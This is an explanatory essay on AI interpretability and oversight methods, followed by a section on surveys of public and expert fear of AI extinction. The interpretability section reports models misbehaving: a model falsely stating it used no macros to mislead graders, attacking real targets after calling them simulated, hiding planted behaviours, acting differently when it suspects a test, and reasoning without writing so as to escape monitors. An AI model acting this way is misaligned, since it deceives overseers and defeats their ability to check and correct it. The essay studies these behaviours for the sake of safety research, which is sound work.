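Researchers can now identify some of the concepts a language model is using, trace a few of its calculations step by step, and translate its internal activity into rough English. These methods fall far short of the reliable scan Amodei hopes for. In one large test, an AI investigator looking for behaviour that researchers had planted in a model found it at most 58% of the time, and the tool that helped it most didn't look inside the model. The reasoning that models write out before they answer is the easiest evidence to read, but it is becoming a poorer guide to what they are doing.

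### Finding concepts in the numbers

A network's weights stay the same from one question to the next, but the numbers its units pass to one another, called activations, change with every word. Interpretability researchers mostly try to work out what these activations stand for.

Studying one unit at a time worked fairly well for early image-recognition networks. Amodei recalls that researchers found a "car detector" that checked whether there were wheels below the car. But in language models, most units respond to many unrelated words and ideas. The network handles more concepts than it has units, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many units. Researchers call such a pattern a feature.

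To find features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express each set of activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary that it learns. A person or another AI then reads the passages where a feature is strongest and gives it a label, such as "hesitating". To check the label, researchers can turn the feature up and watch what the model does. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

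Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them. Nobody knows how much of the model's behaviour those features explain.

Researchers can also trace the circuits through which features activate one another. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". By 2025 researchers had found only a small number of these circuits, mostly by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

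Researchers can still use a trace to settle what happened in a particular case. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number. The trace indicated that the model had worked out the answer while reading the question, and that an "ends in 91" feature had outweighed the "ends in 92" feature from the tool. Other evidence of deception appeared only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone. That reading seems reasonable,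 but the researchers needed several methods to explain a single answer.

### Turning activations into English

The main new method in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper uses two extra copies of the model to describe activations in ordinary English. One copy receives a set of activations and writes a short description of them. The other tries to recreate the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recreated activations are close to the originals, much as you might test a translation by having someone else translate it back.

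The trained pairs score between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 is the score for always guessing the average and 1 is a perfect match. These scores don't mean that the descriptions capture 60 to 80% of the model's thinking, because the missing part could include the thought an auditor most needs to know about.

The two copies might also have developed a private code that only looked like English. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The second copy did almost as well as before, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

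The researchers also checked whether the descriptions matched what the model did next. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit" as a rhyme. They then replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, converted the change back into activations and added it to the model's own. The model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, though the change worked only about half the time.

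The most convincing check of the descriptions involved a real fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that the model was representing the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected bad training data, and they found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

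However, the descriptions contain many false statements, which don't become less common with training. One description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that didn't contain it. Readers can catch that error by checking the text, but they can't check a statement about the model's hidden reasoning this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several words, because these are more likely to be right than single details.

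Longer training can make the descriptions less useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that some kinds of information faded from the descriptions as training went on, even though the reconstructed activations matched the originals more closely. Training rewards whatever helps recreate the activations, which may not be what an auditor wants to know. They also cite a study in which this method and several others that read activations predicted the effect of changing a prompt no better than reading the transcript did. This is a serious limitation, because an explanation of why a model did something should help predict what it would do under different conditions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar criticism in its title. In the Russian case, the description identified the language, but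 the researchers had to search the training data to find out why the model was using it.

### Detectors for one thing at a time

Researchers who already know what to look for can use a simpler method. They collect activations from two groups of examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and have a program find the combination of numbers that best separates the two groups. The resulting detector, often called a probe, takes little computing power to run on new text. But it may detect something that merely accompanied the dishonesty in the examples, such as a longer answer.

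The simplest version subtracts one group of activations from the other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared Opus 4.6's activations on a prompt saying it was being tested with those on a matching prompt, and used the difference as a "being tested" direction. Pushing the model in that direction increased signs of test awareness in the English descriptions on all six tests they tried, and pushing it the other way reduced them. The two methods therefore give consistent results about what the direction represents, although neither can show how strongly the model "believes" it is being tested.

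More ambitious detectors take questions about a model's activations and answer in words. They were less dependable, because rewording a question could change their scores by about ten points and because they confidently made up answers. One explained a response about electronic locks with an unrelated story about memorable brand names.

### What models write down

Most leading models now reason in writing before they answer, and companies often have a second AI read this text for signs of trouble. The text is useful evidence partly because models need written steps to solve some hard problems, just as most people need paper for long multiplication, and those steps leave a record.

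But the record can omit something that affected the model's answer. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Opus 4.6 in a prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user then asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers altered its activations to represent a penalty instead of the reward, it gave odd numbers much more often.

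Researchers found a more worrying example in the training of Mythos Preview. The instructions prohibited macros, which are small stored programs. The model used one anyway and added a line stating that it had used none. Nothing it wrote explained why, but according to a description of its activations, the line was a way to mislead whoever was grading the work.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead readers. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the hacking exercise in which the model had affected real people. Mythos 5 often claimed on invalid grounds that its targets were part of a simulation. Yet it frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Someone who read only its reasoning might have taken the attack for an honest mistake. Anthropic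 had reported in June that when Mythos 5 did something reckless, its internal activity indicated awareness that the action was wrong.

### Can auditors find a planted fault?

Researchers can test these methods by planting a fault in a model and asking others to find it. In an early exercise Amodei describes, several teams found the fault, some with the help of interpretability tools.

A harder test in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2026) used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed quirks in the system that scores AI answers, and to hide that it was doing so. One supposed quirk was that the system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind the model's odd behaviour. The paper reports that, without seeing the training data, auditors that could read the English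 descriptions succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, while auditors with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. Sparse autoencoders revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but did not reveal the motive.

A success rate of 12 to 15% is a real improvement, but it is still very low. If the audits were independent, running 16 of them would give about a 90% chance of at least one correct report. But in an actual investigation, nobody would know which of the 16 reports were correct.

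In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested more methods on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. They had also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses about the hidden behaviour was right.

| Extra tool | Hidden behaviour found |
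|---|---|
| None, only chat | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from a standard set of automated tests | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A second AI that writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models. They raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. When the model had learned from demonstrations, the rate stayed at about 34%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator, a fairly small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes ignored useful tools, failed to separate evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. A better investigator might get more out of the same tools. But a fault that arose by accident might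 be harder to find than one that researchers had chosen because they could describe it.

### When a model suspects a test

Tests of behaviour are informative only if models behave the same way outside them. In December 2026 AISI reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

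Models also show signs of suspecting that they are being tested, even when they don't write it down. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would do damage while coding, such as deleting important files, the English descriptions showed signs of test awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified but below 1% in real conversations. When Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail anyone in Anthropic's blackmail test, one description read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

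Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it treats as real, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of tests and 1% of real situations, testers will see it misbehave 0.4% of the time, while users will see it misbehave almost 10% of the time. This example is extreme, because a model that suspects a test may not be sure of it, and a model may behave well whether or not it suspects one.

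A model can also behave worse when it suspects a test. Mythos 5 wrote that its targets were simulated, and attacked them, so a test that looks fake might exaggerate the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that nothing is real. That is sensible, because a model could mistake real people for simulated ones and harm them.

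Models' suspicion that they are being tested seems to be linked to their choices in a growing share of transcripts. cheema reports that internal readings connected the two in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But the readings don't show whether the model would have chosen differently without the suspicion. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in their investigations of the hacking incident, but disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

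### Is opacity shrinking or growing?

Researchers' tools for reading activations are improving, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties of AI models that monitoring depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind it, says some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

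The clearest change is that models can do more without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models that AISI tested could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do such things unprompted.

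The companies report the same trend. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI found a marked decline in monitorability with Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' thoughts to keep getting harder to monitor, according to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026). OpenAI acknowledges that Astra writes out its reasoning less often but says it did not intend this. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes part of the trend to ordinary progress, because models that are better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without writing. The paper relies on imperfect proxies for monitorability, but if its explanation is right, the problem will grow even if no company tries to make its models less readable.

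Monitoring still works in many cases. AISI thinks it remains useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, as most ambitious plans presumably would. But AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

On balance, AI systems are probably becoming harder to understand in the ways that matter most for everyday oversight. A company can have an AI read a model's written reasoning from a great many sessions. English descriptions of the model's internal activations can't yet replace this, because the method generates hundreds of words or word fragments for each set of activations and so takes too much computation to apply to every word of a long transcript.

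### Will inspection ever be reliable?

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would also bet on a reliable scan for even very advanced AI within five to ten years. In *On optimism for interpretability*, Goodfire is similarly confident that researchers can build the necessary tools before companies widely deploy superintelligence. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a commercial reason for optimism, but rapid progress since 2021 gives that optimism some support.

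Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, used to think interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards on powerful AI, but he now argues against that view in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. One reason for doubt is that finding a deceptive thought is much easier than showing that there isn't one. An auditor who has identified only 3% of a model's concepts, or whose descriptions of them are often wrong, can't rule out a dangerous one.

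Inspecting a model's internals can be valuable even if it misses many dangerous models, as long as it catches some that behavioural tests miss. Suppose each method misses half of all dangerous models. Only a quarter get past both if the failures are independent, but inspection adds nothing if both methods miss the same models. If a model behaves well only because it detects signs of a test, its activations may still show that detection, so the case for combining the methods is fairly good.

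Anthropic doesn't appear to be on course to meet its 2027 target. Its researchers use the English descriptions to audit models before release, and have found real faults this way, including the bad training data behind the Russian answers. But the target requires detecting most problems reliably, and in published tests the internal tools still miss most of the faults that researchers plant. AI might speed up interpretability research, but it would also speed up the development of the models that researchers are trying to understand. Amodei thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so even if he is right about a reliable scan, it could come at least three years too late.

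## Who fears superintelligence, and does not understanding AI explain the fear?

Most Americans are worried that AI could threaten human survival, and many AI researchers give that outcome a probability of 5% or more. People probably distrust AI tools partly because they don't understand AI, but there is little evidence that this explains the fear of extinction. AI researchers who best know the arguments that AI is dangerous tend to be more worried than their colleagues. This doesn't show that knowing the arguments causes the worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read them.

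### What AI researchers expect

The largest set of estimates comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the answers to three versions of a question about human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Each participant saw only one version.

| Event | Replies | Median probability | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
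| Advances in AI cause disaster | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Advances in AI cause disaster within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes disaster | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, yet its median is twice as high. The wording probably explains this, as it did when researchers gave very different dates for automating all tasks and all jobs. "Inability to control" describes how the disaster would happen, which makes it easier to imagine.

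The means are two to three times the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of participants put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. When AI Impacts asked participants to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least 5% to something as bad as extinction.

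All of these answers predate the incidents of 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a more recent Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds, that included smaller disasters. In late 2025, its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. These estimates aren't directly comparable with the earlier 5%, because the study counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. The experts thought that only five of the 24 risks would stay above 10% if people took practical precautions.

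Some insiders now give far higher figures for extinction itself. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman collected several in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), after Anthropic employees' warnings in September. He reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50% and gave no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

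These figures are further apart than they look because they cover different periods. If the danger were the same every year, 10% in a decade would be about 1% a year, and 70% in three years would be about 33% a year. The three men are also not a fair sample of AI researchers, since someone who put the risk at 0.1% would be unlikely to make the news.

Professional forecasters are much less worried than AI experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave it 0.38%. *Are the robots taking over?* (Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain, 2024) concludes from these figures that the threat is low. The superforecasters' estimate may be lower partly because they underestimated AI, since they also underestimated its progress in mathematics more than the experts did. But that can't be the whole explanation,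 because the superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises thought dangerously capable AI likely by 2070 and still put the overall risk at only 1%.

### What the public fears

In late September 2026, 73% of American adults said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

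Headlines can make such results sound more dramatic than they are. Three reports from the same month appear to describe a single Politico poll. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Common Dreams called this fear in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and two days later Landymore (2026) called it terror in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But people can recognize a risk without being terrified of it, as most homeowners do with house fires.

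People also worry more about other people than about machines. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. About three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Most didn't want to abandon AI, though. 47% wanted American companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar preference for slowing AI over stopping it.

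The public's estimate of the chance of extinction is harder to measure. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. Their estimates were far lower when the question included the odds of other rare events for comparison. Any single percentage for what the public expects therefore mostly reflects how the question was asked.

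Some critics complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines about existential risks from AI, others saw five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

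In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who saw these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, the difference was small, in the opposite direction, and could easily have been due to chance.

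One reason for caution about the ratings is that participants thought existential risks, immediate harms and AI's benefits would all have about the same impact if they happened. They probably gave a high score to anything that sounded serious, which left little room on a ten-point scale to rate human extinction above more misinformation.

The experiments also measured only what individuals think. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they leave open whether warnings about extinction divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention. This could happen even if people can worry about two risks at once, because funders can't spend the same money on both.

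### Distrust of a tool

If people fear AI because they don't understand it, explaining it should calm them. Psychologists have mostly tested this idea on everyday AI tools.

The psychologist Julian De Freitas and his colleagues reviewed why people resist AI tools. Haslam (2023), a co-author of the review, summarised it for general readers in *Overcoming our psychological barriers to embracing AI*. The article lists five reasons: people see AI as opaque, unfeeling, rigid, too autonomous and non-human. The first is opacity, and Haslam thinks people distrust and fear what seems mysterious, sometimes so much that they rely on human judgement when an AI tool would do better. A clear explanation can help, but a very simple one can backfire because it makes people doubt that the tool is sophisticated enough for the job.

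Haslam mentions films about AI taking over the world in his discussion of autonomy, not opacity. The remedy he suggests there is to let people keep some control over the tools and to make the tools behave predictably, rather than to explain them. So even a review that puts opacity first connects the fear of a takeover with autonomy.

An experiment with AI doctors shows that their explanations don't calm everyone. Yang and Sundar (2025), in *AI anxiety*, distinguish a lasting tendency to feel anxious about AI from the anxiety a person feels at a given moment. They assigned 346 people to a human or an AI doctor, who either did or didn't explain the diagnosis. When the AI doctor explained its diagnosis, people with a strong tendency to AI anxiety felt calmer, but people with a weak tendency felt more anxious. A human doctor's explanations had no significant effect of this kind. Perhaps the AI's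 explanation reminded people with a weak tendency that its diagnosis could be wrong, though that is a guess.

Explanations can increase trust without showing how an AI really reached its decision. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) did not show participants the raw reasoning of Google's Gemini, which was too long for them to read. Instead, the researchers had a model turn it into three reasons for the decision, written in the first person as if the AI were still working it out. Any trust this text produced therefore came from a polished account rather than the original reasoning.

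In one respect, distrusting an AI tool is nearly the opposite of fearing extinction from AI. A patient who distrusts an AI doctor worries that it is bad at its job, while someone who fears superintelligence worries that AI will be extremely good at achieving its aims. A convincing explanation of a difficult diagnosis might remove the patient's distrust but add to the fear of superintelligence.

### Fear of the singularity itself

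Very few psychologists have studied fear of the singularity directly. *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 159 Americans recruited online. Participants rated seven statements about fear, such as one about being concerned that AI would surpass human intelligence and become uncontrollable. The average rating was 3.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, a little above the midpoint.

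People who feared the singularity more tended to have less favourable attitudes to AI, with a correlation of −0.30. The two measures share about 9% of their variation, so plenty of people fear the singularity and still like AI, or dislike AI for other reasons.

In the study, 39% of the participants could program, which allows a rough test of whether technical knowledge reduces fear. Those who couldn't program were slightly more afraid, but the correlation was only 0.14 and not statistically significant. With so few participants, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.3. Programmers expected slightly less harmful consequences from a singularity, a difference that was only just significant. Coelho and colleagues also write that programmers had more favourable attitudes to AI, but the correlation in their results is 0.00. Women reported more fear than men, and this difference was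 clearer than any between programmers and non-programmers.

The researchers didn't ask how well people understood AI or whether its opacity bothered them, and a single survey can't show what causes what. Knowing how to program is also a poor measure of understanding neural networks, and programmers may be more aware than most people that nobody can debug a language model like ordinary software.

Coelho and colleagues nevertheless recommend education campaigns, partly because other researchers have found more existential anxiety among people who rarely use AI and think badly of it. Getting used to AI may well calm people, but fear of AI may also lead people to avoid it.

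People can use AI without understanding it. In July 2026 researchers surveyed 5,154 American adults about AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* quotes one of the researchers, Ognyanova, as concluding that use "appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge". Someone who chats with an AI every day may therefore stop fearing it without learning why it answers as it does.

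### Do the people who understand AI best fear it less?

Hilliard and colleagues argue that lack of education about AI is a main cause of concern about existential risk. They don't test this, but many AI researchers would agree. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 55% of the researchers who answered the question attributed people's concerns about future AI "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research.

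A comparison of two surveys seems to fit the idea that people fear superintelligence because they don't understand AI. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in a 2024 survey. But undergraduates differ from voters in age and much else, and Coelho and colleagues found practically no correlation between education and fear of the singularity.

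Misunderstanding can't explain the concern of people who know the technology well. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, signed the 2023 statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with them, puts the risk at practically zero. Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. All four men know how developers train a neural network, so they must disagree about something else.

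The gap between experts and superforecasters also counts against the idea that ignorance causes fear. Superforecasters generally know less about AI than the experts, yet they put the probability of extinction at about an eighth of the experts' estimate. Their forecasting skill may make up for what they don't know about AI, but if ignorance of AI were the main source of fear, their estimates would probably be higher.

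AI Impacts asked researchers whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices. It defined true reasons as a correct account of the internal process, in terms people could understand. The median answer among 912 researchers was "unlikely", defined as a 10 to 40% chance, and only 20% gave better than even odds. The recent decline in how much models write down suggests that this pessimism was reasonable.

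Most of these researchers expected AI to remain opaque, but their typical estimate of disaster was only 5 or 10%, so they evidently didn't think that opacity alone made disaster likely. Their expectations for 2043 fit this. Of the participants, 69% thought it likely that some advanced AI systems would often surprise people. But of the eleven traits that AI Impacts asked about, taking action to gain power was the only one that the typical researcher gave less than an even chance.

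To look more closely at what experts know, Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 took part. They rated their familiarity with four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, although it is central to the argument that AI could be dangerous, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

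Experts who knew the safety concepts were more worried. For example, 41% of those unfamiliar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors) agreed that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the concept. Experts who knew about instrumental convergence were also less likely to agree that others overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

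However, the most concerned experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others. The link between understanding AI and fearing it therefore depends on whether "understanding" means knowing how to build AI or knowing the theory of how it might go wrong.

Field concludes that some scepticism about the danger may come from not knowing the arguments. That is possible, but people who already worry about AI may also be more likely to learn the arguments. The safety researchers in the sample may also have a large effect on the results, although there were at most about ten of them. Most came from the Cambridge fellowship programme through which Field ran the survey, and they answered very differently from everyone else. Their average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics.

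AI Impacts found the same pattern in a much larger sample. Researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or a similar disaster, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. As AI Impacts acknowledges, thinking about a subject presumably improves people's predictions, but concern also makes people think about it more. Answers hardly differed between researchers at companies and those at universities, with a median of 5% for both.

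### Does learning more change people's minds?

Measuring people's opinions before and after giving them new information can avoid part of this problem. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* tested ten arguments that AI is dangerous, including the black-box argument that developers don't understand the systems they train. Each participant estimated the probability that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a substantial loss of power, read one argument, then estimated it again. Some people read a control argument, which was only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

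In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged. The black-box argument was among the least effective at raising estimates, and an appeal to expert opinion was the least effective. The most effective arguments were about ordinary human activity getting out of control, such as the argument from "catastrophic tools". *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* describes this as the argument that AI will help people develop harmful technologies and give many more people access to them. The result is consistent with the Quinnipiac poll, in which more people feared human misuse of AI than feared autonomous AI.

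The poll is weak evidence that opacity is not the main reason for the public's fear, though one might expect an argument about opacity to do better if it were. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", and only about 45 people read each argument in the main round. If their estimates varied as widely as the researchers' did in 2023, the poll would have a good chance of detecting a difference between two groups of that size only if it were at least about 14 percentage points. Participants also rated the argument about music as the third most compelling, so they may not have read very carefully. People who have already heard that AI is a black box also have no reason to raise their estimates when they hear it again.

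A talk had a larger effect on newcomers. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about his and Yudkowsky's book, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions. Kestin and Soares compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. The median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% band to 60–80%. Most people gave the same answer both times, and the mean rose by only about six percentage points, to 57%, so the median overstates the change.

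Before the event, people who had heard only a little about the subject were about as worried as the ten who called themselves experts. Afterward, 60% of the newcomers raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

The audience's estimates were high to begin with because they had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The study had no control group, one of its two authors was the speaker, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with him. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that informing the public will calm it down. The book argues that developers can't tell what drives they have given an AI, so a newcomer who followed the argument might learn more about AI and fear it more.

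Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, reports an even stronger effect. In Wilson's pilot experiment, people spent an average of three minutes on material about AI's catastrophic risks, and 79% said they had become more concerned. But people who are asked whether they are more worried right after reading about a danger can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

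Experts' opinions seem harder to change. Field gave each participant one of four short texts, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and an ordinary news article as a control. The participants' opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to rule out chance.

### An experiment that would test the explanation

None of these studies changed how well people understood AI and then measured their fear of catastrophe. Yang and Sundar varied the explanation but measured anxiety about a medical consultation. AI Impacts, Wilson, and Kestin and Soares measured concern about catastrophe but gave people arguments about danger rather than teaching them how AI works.

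A good experiment would also have to separate two meanings of "not understanding AI". People may mean that they don't understand it themselves, which a lesson could change, or that nobody fully understands it, which a lesson would only make clearer. The first might cause a vague fear of the unknown, while the second gives even a well-informed person a reason to worry.

Researchers could test both by randomly assigning people to four groups. Two groups would get a clear lesson on how developers train a language model, and the other two would read something neutral of the same length. One group from each pair would then read about what researchers can already see inside AI models, and the other about what they still can't see. All of the material would be true. Everyone would then say how much they trusted an AI tool with a particular job and how likely they thought human extinction was, and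 answer again a month later.

If people fear AI because they don't understand it themselves, the lesson should lower their estimates of the risk of extinction. If they fear it because nobody understands it, the lesson might raise their estimates, and reading about successful interpretability research should lower them. If they mostly fear what other people will do with AI, neither text should make much difference. The answers about the tool would show whether fear of extinction changes when trust in the tool does.

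The researchers would need about 330 people in each group, or some 1,300 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between any two groups. This assumes the answers vary about as much as they did among AI researchers in 2023. The study would be large but feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited eight times as many people.

A more direct survey could ask experts for the probability of extinction as things stand, and then for the probability if developers could always read an AI system's true reasons. The difference would show how much of the danger each expert attributes to opacity. A researcher who gave 10% both times would have to be worried about something other than opacity, such as a government using obedient AI to seize power.
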